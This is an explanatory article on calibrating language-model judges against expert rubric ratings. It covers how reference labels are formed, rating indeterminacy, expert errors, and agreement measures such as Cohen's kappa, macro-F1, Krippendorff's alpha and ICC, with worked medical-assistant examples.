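# Calibrating AI judgments against expert rubric ratings

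## Rubrics, expert raters and model judges

Calibrating an AI judge against expert ratings means using a small number of grades from qualified people to check and correct a much larger number of grades from a language model. People do this because many AI outputs have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test or run code to see whether it works, but it cannot grade a summary of a patient's history, or a reply to someone asking whether a headache is dangerous, in the same way. Many different responses would be good, and bad ones go wrong in different ways.

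The oldest inexpensive substitutes for human graders of AI text are formulas such as BLEU, for machine translation, and ROUGE, for summarization. They count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, and they give the same result every time. But *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such metrics require a target that someone can formalize in advance, and a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly. Human graders can handle unexpected wording, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A large language model can also follow grading instructions and return a verdict on each output, for as many outputs as the budget allows.

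### What the graders work from

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with rules for scoring an output on each. A criterion is one line of the rubric, which a grader marks as met or not met, or scores on a short scale. "Tells the user to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain" is a criterion. Criteria can carry weights, and some describe content that an answer should avoid, so that meeting them costs points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, add up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divide by the sum of the positive weights:

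$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the weight, and a negative total counts as 0. An answer that meets a criterion worth 3 points, misses one worth 2, and loses 2 points for an unsafe dose scores (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2.

Some graders give one overall score instead of combining scores for separate criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate scores because a strong impression on one criterion otherwise influences the rest, and because an overall score doesn't show which criterion caused a problem. The type of scale may also matter. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, their Gemini judge matched the reference label for 87% of the yes/no verdicts on factual accuracy. On four criteria with graded scales, it matched only 38 to 58%, though it was usually within one step. Because the test had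 only one yes/no criterion, this is weak evidence that the scale caused the difference.

An expert rating is the score that a qualified person gives an output under the rubric. Experts differ, so someone has to decide how to turn their ratings into one reference label, the score treated as correct. Chrome for Developers' practical guide, *Build an expert judge*, recommends using an odd number of raters, at least three, and taking the majority verdict. A majority vote gives the same label whether the experts split two to one or agreed completely. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, have a senior expert settle each disagreement, but turn to a larger group when reasonable experts are deeply divided.

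The judge is a language model that scores outputs under the rubric. You et al. write its verdict as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the output and $C$ is everything else the model receives, including the rubric and perhaps a reference answer or a few graded examples. If an answer names a dose and $C$ contains no current prescribing information, the judge can check the dose only against what it learned in training. In Autorubric, the model receives each criterion in a separate request and returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation.

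### One answer through the loop

When developers evaluate a medical assistant, for example, a model judge scores every answer, and an expert grades a small random sample under the same rubric. The answers with both kinds of score make up the calibration set. Comparing the two shows how often, and in which direction, the judge departs from the expert's grades, which serve as reference labels. Developers can then change the judge, by rewriting its instructions or adding graded examples, or leave it as it is and adjust its scores. After this correction, they might use the scores to publish a pass rate, to train the assistant, or to decide on escalation, which means sending a doubtful item to a person. The calibration layer is everything between the raw scores and their use.

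The comparison is of little value unless the expert grades independently of the judge. Chrome for Developers suggests saving time by having a model draft the labels and experts audit them, but seeing a model's labels first also makes the experts more likely to agree with the judge, whether or not it is right. Once the experts' standards are settled, corrections should be made only to the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues freeze their standards after deciding how experts will label, then revise the judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

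Evaluators sometimes reuse experts' rubrics and grades from earlier work. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, on 41,180 criteria. The criteria came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. To check GPT-4.1's grading, the researchers drew 3,000 rows from HealthBench's file of physician grades and compared the model's verdicts with 6,200 grades from physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on macro-F1, an agreement measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally and reaches 1 for a perfect match. This was as expected, since HealthBench's developers had reported 0.709.

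The physicians, however, had graded other AI responses, and only on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. In the new study, 35,028 of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, so the evidence that the judge grades like a physician is indirect for about 85% of the verdicts.

How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a model judge may replace human raters where stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, but expert ratings are the standard for safety assessment and mental health.

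### Three meanings of "calibration"

Among examiners, calibration means training human raters to a common standard. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a handbook from the American organization behind the GRE admissions test, describes the usual procedure. Before a scoring session, raters grade sample responses for which a group of experts has already agreed on scores. Those who fall short may try again, retrain or leave the session. This is meant to prevent rater drift, a change over time in the standards that raters apply. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. They found that the effect of first-day calibration lasted through at least three scoring days, so the GRE may not need daily calibration.

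With model judges, calibration usually means bringing the judge's scores onto the human scale. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had four models rate recorded conversations from 0 to 10. They found that the models used the scale differently, and that one consistently scored too low. To correct for this, they have each new judge rate an anchor set of 32 conversations with known human scores. A formula then shifts and stretches the judge's scores until their average and spread match the human ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) explains that this kind of mapping is appealing because it needs only a small set of human labels and leaves the model unchanged. Some researchers use the word "calibration" more loosely, as Rao and Callison-Burch do when they also apply it to putting graded examples in the judge's prompt.

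Matching a judge's scores to the human scale does not make its ranking more accurate, because shifting and stretching the scores does not change their order. The best judge that Züfle and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order, and their formula cannot raise it.

Statisticians and forecasters use "calibration" for the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a judge attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 verdicts, experts should agree with about 90 of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common measure, the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ verdicts into $B$ bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of verdicts that match the human ones, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

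$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

If a model judge gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence and experts agree with only 70 of them, that confidence bin has a gap of 0.2. A poor judge can have a low calibration error. For example, a judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an error of zero.

Calibrating a model judge against expert rubric ratings mainly means training the raters to a common standard and then fitting the judge's scores to theirs. Stated confidence matters mostly for choosing which items to escalate.

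### From examiners to model judges

*A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a 1912 study in which Starch and Elliott found that teachers gave widely different marks to the same English script. Starch and Elliott expected marks in mathematics to be more consistent, but they were less so. They thought this was partly because some teachers marked down untidy work. Training does not eliminate these differences. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi repeated the experiment with teachers who had trained in a common scheme, and 73 of them gave one paper marks from 50 to 96.

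Examining boards turned to shared instructions and supervision. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* from 1922 describes readers working "under the eyes of vigilant chiefs anxious to secure uniformity". For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 student papers without such supervision or a common standard. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between readers was 0.31.

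Standardizing how examiners mark is now routine. Ofqual, which regulates school examinations in England, explains in *How GCSE and A Level marking works* that examiners must first show on real student answers that they can mark to the required standard. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* cites research that casts doubt on whether the traditional meetings for agreeing that standard help experienced examiners.

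Ellis Page argued in 1966 that computers could grade essays, and two years later published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. ETS began using its own engine, e-rater, commercially in 1999. Engines of this type measure features such as grammatical accuracy and sophistication of vocabulary, and combine them to best predict human ratings on a training sample. ETS concludes that the evidence for a machine's scores can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human ratings behind them. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) consider the move from these engines to generative AI, which spares developers much of the work of designing features by hand.

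From 2017, AI researchers trained reward models on people's choices between two outputs. The reward model learned to predict which output a person would prefer, and researchers used its predictions to train another model. By 2022, OpenAI was using this method to make language models follow instructions.

Model judges in the present sense date from 2023, when researchers began prompting general-purpose language models to grade. You et al. describe two early lines of work. In MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two projects for ranking chatbots, the grader picks the better of two answers. In G-Eval, the model scores a text against explicit criteria, which is closer to what an examiner does. Rao and Callison-Burch complain that the field has not yet systematically applied what educational measurement learned over decades about rubrics and raters.

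### An example with 200 double-graded answers

Suppose a company grades its medical assistant on one pass/fail criterion: whether the answer tells the user which symptoms need urgent care. Experts and a model judge both grade the same 200 randomly drawn answers. The judge passes 126 of the 140 answers that the experts pass, and 18 of the 60 that they fail.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
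|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Experts fail | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The judge alone then grades 2,000 further answers and passes 69% of them.

On the 200 double-graded answers, the judge passed 144 and the experts passed 140, so the judge's mistakes nearly cancel in the totals. But one in eight of the judge's passes went to an answer that the experts failed, and how closely the mistakes cancel depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the batch. The judge's 69% pass rate on the other 2,000 answers may therefore be off, and no expert has graded any of them. If the experts' verdict counts as the truth, what is the true pass rate for the 2,000?

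## When an expert rating can serve as ground truth

In the 200-answer example, an answer counts as passing if the experts pass it. But the company wants to know whether the answer really tells users which symptoms need urgent care, and all it has is the marks of people who read it. Getting from the marks to the fact takes four premises:

1. Each answer either meets the criterion or does not.
2. Qualified experts can tell which.
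3. Experts who follow the rubric grade that quality, and not some other one.
4. Where individual experts slip or disagree, combining their ratings recovers the right verdict.

If all four conditions hold, the reference labels are as good as an answer key. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't give a definite answer to a criterion that has none or correct a mistake that the whole profession makes.

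### How HealthBench made its labels

OpenAI had 262 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, they decided what a good response should include and avoid, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. The exact number of points depends only on their judgment. *Does the Citation Matter?* quotes two of these criteria. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

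The 34 recurring criteria, called consensus criteria, cover behavior that physicians agreed was particularly important, such as sending a user to emergency care when the symptoms require it. Physicians also read model responses and marked whether each one met the consensus criteria that applied to it. *Does the Citation Matter?* checked its judge on a sample with an average of about two physician grades per item. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, so the grades alone do not provide a reference label for every item.

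Physicians chose the criteria for HealthBench, set their weights, and graded whether responses met them. Even if an AI judge matched every grade, that would not show that the physicians had chosen the right criteria or weights.

### Criteria with more than one reasonable verdict

The criterion "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" has a definite answer, while "explains the risks clearly" is more open to interpretation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a criterion has several valid interpretations, so a rater may find more than one verdict reasonable. Evaluators usually hide this by making raters pick exactly one verdict, which is called forced choice. They can instead ask for every verdict the rater considers reasonable, called the "response set". On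 a yes/no criterion, this can be "met", "not met" or both.

Their rating model connects the two kinds of answer. Let $\theta$ be the shares of raters who hold each response set, and $O$ the shares who pick each verdict under forced choice. Then

$$O = F\theta$$

where $F$ contains the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given verdict. Raters who accept only one verdict pick that one. Those who accept both have to break the tie somehow, and $F$ describes how they do it.

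Suppose 30% of raters accept only "met", 30% accept only "not met", and 40% accept both and choose at random. If every rater must pick one answer, the ratings split evenly. They would also split evenly if half the raters accepted only "met" and half accepted only "not met". Yet 70% of raters find "met" reasonable in the first population, and only 50% do in the second. An evaluator cannot tell the two populations apart from forced-choice ratings, however many they collect.

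Forced-choice ratings can mislead when choosing a judge. Suppose a model accepts each verdict exactly as often as the first group of raters, but always answers "not met" when it accepts both. Under forced choice, it passes the answer 30% of the time, while the raters pass it 50% of the time. The model looks like a poor judge because it breaks ties differently. Another model could match the raters' 50% while accepting quite different verdicts.

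One of Guerdan and colleagues' tasks was rating online comments for toxicity. Suppose a website wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called toxic. Raters must pick one label, and for one comment 40% choose "toxic" and 60% choose "not toxic". If 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the share who find that label reasonable is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The website should therefore remove the comment, even though a majority vote on the forced choices would keep it.

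To see how much this affects the choice of judge, the researchers tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which also covered qualities such as relevance and factual consistency. They measured how well the judges filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by the usual method, agreement with forced-choice labels, did as much as 31% worse than judges selected by comparing response sets. In one comparison, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the usual method.

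The 31% is the largest gap, and it rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained people's forced choices but not their response sets, so the researchers reconstructed the sets. They assumed a range of rates, taken from the models' behavior, at which a person who had picked one verdict would also accept the other. For the fluency of summaries, for example, the chance that a model that had answered "no" would also accept "yes" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. For the toxicity task, they also chose comments on which raters had split. The experiment shows how badly forced choice can mislead if people resemble models in this respect, but it does not establish how often real raters would accept a second verdict.

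Guerdan and colleagues would remove the indeterminacy where possible, by defining the criterion fully or adding a clearly defined "maybe", and would otherwise collect response sets. If an evaluator already has forced-choice ratings, a small sample of items that raters grade with both forced choices and response sets is enough to estimate $F$ and recover much of the lost information.

With response sets, a rater may tick both verdicts out of ignorance. A physician who cannot remember the maximum dose of a drug may find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable, even though only one is correct. Raters need a separate way to say that they don't know. Otherwise an evaluator may mistake a gap in their knowledge for ambiguity in the criterion.

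Even in the exact sciences, a question can have more than one correct answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with numerical answers worked out by experts. After the final runs, they found that two of the prompts left conventions unstated, so more than one answer was correct. Their grading key accepts the conventions they saw the agents use, but an agent that made another legitimate choice would still fail.

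### Two readings of "promptly"

Suppose a rubric contains the criterion "advises seeking care promptly". A healthy adult reports two days of burning urination without fever, and the assistant recommends seeing a doctor within two days. An emergency department clinician marks the criterion as not met. She takes "promptly" to mean today, because an infection can spread to the kidneys. A family doctor marks it as met. He also knows about the risk to the kidneys but considers it small over two days, and in his clinic an appointment within 48 hours is prompt.

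Both experts have read the answer correctly and may agree about every medical fact in the case, but they disagree about how much delay the word allows.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, distinguishes two sources of this problem. An instruction is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, and ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what its author meant. The word "promptly" is vague, and the criterion would also be ambiguous if graders couldn't tell whether the answer should recommend care now or only if the symptoms get worse. Adding a time limit would fix the vagueness, but fixing the ambiguity would require a sentence about the situation the author had in mind.

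Asking more clinicians would make the label more stable, but it would not settle what "promptly" means. If 60% of clinicians read it as "today" and so answer "not met", the majority of a three-person panel will answer "not met" about 65% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel about 98% of the time. The larger panel's label is highly reliable, since another 101 clinicians would almost always produce the same one, but it only shows which reading is more common among clinicians.

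The company could rewrite the criterion as "advises seeking care within 24 hours". Both clinicians would then mark it as not met, although neither has changed their mind about what the patient should do. With "within 72 hours", both would mark it as met. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice affects the pass rate. In the 200-answer example, the experts passed 140 answers, or 70%. If ten of those passes depended on a lenient reading of "urgent", a stricter definition would lower the pass rate to 65% with no change in the assistant. Evaluators often notice ambiguous wording only when they see real answers, which is one reason criteria change during grading.

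Response sets can help diagnose the disagreement before anyone rewrites the criterion. If both clinicians tick both verdicts, each recognizes the other's reading, and the company can set whichever limit suits its purpose. If each insists on a single verdict, they probably disagree about the proper standard of care. The company should then consult a guideline or a senior clinician, because rewording the criterion can't resolve that dispute.

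### When the experts are wrong

Specialist physicists supplied the problems for *TheoPhysEval*, often adapting calculations from their own recent papers, but some of their solutions were wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first counted several answers from the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as errors. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, the agent's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. On a test of this size, each mistake in the key lowers a model's score by two percentage points if the model's answer was right.

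The experts had favorable conditions because they chose the problems and solved them in their own time. A physician grading a long queue of chatbot answers may have a few minutes for each. Physicists can also settle a dispute by redoing the calculation, without deciding whose authority counts for more, but much medical advice has no comparable check.

The researchers found these mistakes by re-examining solutions where the agent and the key differed, so they could have missed mistakes that both made. Two long decimal numbers rarely match by luck, but they can match because of a common source. Here, a common source is possible because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own solutions, and the agents knew much of the literature that the experts relied on.

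On a yes/no criterion, the judge and the experts can easily agree by chance. In the 200-answer example, they agree on 168 answers and disagree on 32. If a panel reviews only the 32 and sides with the judge on eight, the judge's agreement with the corrected labels rises to 176. This kind of review can only raise the figure, because it leaves out the answers that the judge and the experts both got wrong. Including a random sample of the 168 would reveal some of those errors.

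An expert's rating can still be valuable when the model may be able to solve problems the expert can't, provided that answers are easier to check than to produce. A physicist can often confirm a solution by substituting it into the equation, even if she could not have found it herself. If she has no way to check an answer, her rating only records whether it fits what experts currently believe. She will then reject correct answers that are unfamiliar and accept familiar mistakes, and a judge fitted to such ratings will learn to do the same.

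Current expert belief is arguably the best standard available. A hospital may also have good reasons to want answers that follow accepted practice, even where a model has spotted a flaw in it, because doctors and patients can hold someone to a published guideline. The hospital can then reasonably treat the label as ground truth, but only about whether an answer follows accepted practice, and it should describe its pass rate in those terms.

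*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from advice that verified physicians gave in online medical communities, but first checks that advice against outside evidence. A language model compares each piece of advice with guidelines and research papers that it retrieves, and the researchers discard the whole case if the evidence contradicts any piece. This should remove some of the physicians' errors, but it will also remove cases where the physician knew better than the retrieved text, and it cannot catch a mistake that physicians and guidelines share. The expert standard also becomes less independent of the kind of system under test, because it depends partly on a model's reading of the evidence.

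Expertise also depends on the criterion. A physician can judge whether a dose is safe, but she is a poor judge of whether a layperson can follow the explanation, because she already understands it. A few patients who read the answer and explain it back would give better evidence.

### What the rubric leads experts to grade

Experts can apply every criterion correctly and still miss the quality that the evaluator cares about. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually direct test of this, because physicians both wrote the benchmark and took it. It has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes/no criteria each, and 141 physicians helped build it. A physician other than the author reviewed each case, and senior clinicians later audited a random sample of about 20% of the remaining cases.

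The researchers then asked physicians from China's top class of hospitals to write answers to 285 cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven AI models averaged between 40% and 52% on the benchmark, even though the researchers had screened out cases that earlier models found easy.

The models may have scored higher because their answers were better, but a 30-criterion rubric also rewards thoroughness, and a busy doctor may leave out most of what it lists because the patient doesn't need it. The two sets of scores are also not strictly comparable, because physicians graded the physicians' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models'. GPT-5.1 was stricter than a judge that the researchers had trained on physicians' labels. Most of the physicians who wrote or scored answers were residents. Physicians met ten criteria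 on average, and Zheng and colleagues give a model credit only from the tenth criterion upward. They say this threshold measures coverage and does not certify that an answer is clinically safe.

If good doctors regularly miss two-thirds of the criteria, a high score shows that an answer is comprehensive, but it may not be the answer a doctor would want the patient to read. An evaluator could ask experts for an overall verdict before they see the rubric, then study the answers where the verdict and the score conflict.

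The weights given to criteria also affect whether an expert rating can serve as ground truth. *ClinConsensus* weights every criterion equally, so an answer loses as much for omitting a follow-up date as for omitting an urgent warning. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights do not capture how severe an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work. HealthBench addresses this problem by assigning different points to different criteria, but choosing those points requires another judgment that might be wrong.

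The source of a criterion can also narrow what it rewards. In *LiveMedBench*, a small language model turns each physician's advice into criteria. An answer meets one of these criteria if it identifies norovirus as the likely cause. That makes one doctor's online diagnosis the standard, and an answer that names another plausible cause loses the points. An error in a criterion affects every answer that the judge scores with it. To check for such errors, Yan and colleagues had two physicians assess whether 292 criteria from 50 cases were clinically accurate and relevant.

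### Combining several ratings

Pooling expert ratings reduces random errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five is right about 94%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time on a difficult item, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Mistakes are also often not independent. For example, physicians who all learned the same outdated guideline can agree on the wrong verdict.

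The choice of method matters most on graded scales. Suppose two panels of five experts each rate a different answer from 1 to 5:

| Method | Ratings 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | Ratings 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Adjudication | Depends on the reason for the split | Probably 2 or 3 |
| Full distribution | 60% gave 1, 40% gave 5 | 40% gave 2, 60% gave 3 |

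Averaging suits ratings that scatter around a common value, as the second panel's do. For the first panel, it produces a middling score that none of the five experts would defend. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be false if 1 means "dangerous". Taking the most common score avoids both problems, but it discards the ratings of the two experts who thought the answer was excellent.

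In adjudication, someone examines a disagreement and decides, as the senior expert does in Goldfarb and colleagues' procedure. The adjudicator can consider the reasons behind the ratings. If two experts gave a 5 because they overlooked a dangerous dose, she can overrule them, and if they were the only ones who read to the end, she can overrule the other three. The physicists' corrections in *TheoPhysEval* worked like this. A vote would have been little use there, because Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. But on a vague criterion, the adjudicator may impose her own threshold, and her label will look as authoritative as any other.

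Keeping the full distribution of expert ratings is the natural choice for an indeterminate criterion, since an evaluator can compare how often the judge and the experts give each verdict. But it requires enough raters. With two physicians per answer, as in much of HealthBench's grading, the share who mark a criterion as met can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A 60/40 split also looks the same whether the minority was careless or applied a different, defensible standard. And keeping the distribution only postpones the decision, since a company that has to decide whether to release an assistant still needs a cutoff.

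Independent rating and adjudication can be combined. Experts can first rate each item independently, and an adjudicator can then review only the items on which they disagree and write down her reasons. The company can keep the original ratings with the final label, since the label does not show how the experts split. This costs little more than adjudication alone.

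## Measuring agreement between raters

If the company keeps its experts' original ratings, it can measure how closely the experts agree with one another. The same statistics can measure how closely a judge agrees with the experts. These statistics can give very different numbers for the same ratings because each one ignores some aspect of agreement.

### Agreement on yes/no verdicts

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters score alike:

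$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with matching scores}}{\text{all items}}$$

In the 200-answer example, the judge and the experts agree on 168 answers, or 84%. Percent agreement works for any set of categories, but it doesn't account for how far apart two scores are or how often raters would agree by chance. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, gives the example of two raters who each label a random 10% of people as depressed and can expect to agree on 82% of the people.

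Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares the observed agreement with this kind of luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from two raters who keep their own pass rates but hand out their verdicts at random. The experts pass 70% of the answers and the judge passes 72%, so

$$p_e = 0.70 \times 0.72 + 0.30 \times 0.28 = 0.588$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.588}{1 - 0.588} \approx 0.61$$

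Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level. It suits two raters who sort items into unordered categories. It ignores how far apart two scores are, and it does not show whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the experts.

HealthBench's developers used macro-F1 instead. For each verdict $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of items to which both the judge and the experts gave that verdict, $FP_c$ the number to which only the judge gave it, and $FN_c$ the number to which only the experts did. With $K$ possible verdicts,

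$$F_{1,c} = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c F_{1,c}$$

In the example, the score is 252/284 = 0.89 for passes and 84/116 = 0.72 for fails, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.81. This measure suits categories when the evaluator has a reference label and cares about the rare verdict as much as the common one. It does not correct for chance agreement. A judge that passed a random 70% of the answers would score about 0.5, so HealthBench's 0.709 is closer to guessing than it looks.

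Researchers disagree about which type of measure to use. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing a judge, because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) takes the opposite view for subjective ratings, where treating the median expert's score as the truth hides how much the experts differ. Each position is reasonable for the kind of data it addresses. If two physicians grade the same answers, neither's grades can be treated as the truth, so kappa is the natural choice. If a panel has agreed on the labels using clear criteria, counting the judge's errors makes more sense.

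### When nearly every answer passes

Suppose experts pass 190 of 200 answers and a judge passes all 200. The judge agrees with the experts on 95% of the answers, even though it misses all 10 that fail. Chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is zero.

Kappa can also be close to zero when raters have paid attention. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger panels, was 0.027. On five other items, all the raters gave the same answer for every extract, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed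 by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. This can happen when nearly all scores are the same and the raters' few lower scores fall on different items.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The cause is easier to see with a judge whose skill stays fixed. In the 200-answer example, the judge passes 90% of the answers that the experts pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of those that they fail (its specificity). If those two rates stay the same and only the share of good answers changes, the statistics come out as follows:

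| Answers that truly pass | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.53 |

As the assistant improves, percent agreement goes up and kappa goes down, though the judge is no better or worse. An evaluator therefore can't compare kappas from two batches with very different pass rates and conclude that one judge is better.

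However, the low kappa is only partly an artifact, because most of the judge's fail verdicts are wrong. At a 95% pass rate, the judge fails 130 of every 1,000 answers, and only 35 of those are bad.

Some researchers switch to measures that stay high when one verdict dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For yes/no verdicts, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the raters' average pass rate. Both have a serious weakness as tests of a judge, since the judge that passes everything gets 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1.

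Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, works better here. It is 0.80 in every row of the table and 0.50 for the judge that passes everything. It does not depend on how common failures are, so an evaluator still needs the pass rate to know how far to trust a fail verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from the effect of lopsided labels. For yes/no verdicts, publishing the two-by-two table of counts is even better, because readers can compute any of these statistics from it.

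Percent agreement and kappa can also differ because they are calculated on different items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges with the labels in three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judge with the highest kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman et al. attribute the gap to chance agreement under balanced labels, but with two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. They left items that people had called ties out of the percentage, and if kappa includes them, the two figures cover different sets of comparisons.

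### Graded scores and larger panels

On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which one rater gave score $i$ and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A one-point gap between scores counts 1 and a four-point gap counts 16. The measure suits two raters and an ordered scale. Like averaging, it treats every step on the scale as equal, even if the steps differ in meaning.

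Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and with panels where some raters skipped some items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool. The evaluator chooses the measure of disagreement, which is 0 or 1 for unordered categories and the squared difference for numerical scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, 12 items and seven missing scores. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as category names and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, so anyone reporting alpha should state which measure of disagreement they used.

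One item can change alpha substantially in a small sample. In *krippendorffsalpha*, Hughes (2021) removed from the same data an item to which the four observers had given four different scores, and the category version of alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.86. With all the items included, the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 1.

Alpha does not depend on which rater gave which score. In the 200-answer example it is 0.61, the same as kappa, because the judge and the experts pass nearly the same share of answers. When one rater is much more lenient, alpha is usually lower than kappa, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate.

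The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores from two or more raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

This is the version for absolute agreement. The version for consistency leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$, so it is unaffected when one rater scores everything higher than another. There are also separate versions for a single rater's score and for the average of a panel, which is more reliable. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six common variants, and a reader cannot tell from "ICC = 0.8" alone which one the evaluator computed.

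The choice of measure can change the conclusion completely. Suppose an expert gives ten answers each a score of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores every one of the 40 answers exactly one point lower:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.67 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
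| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

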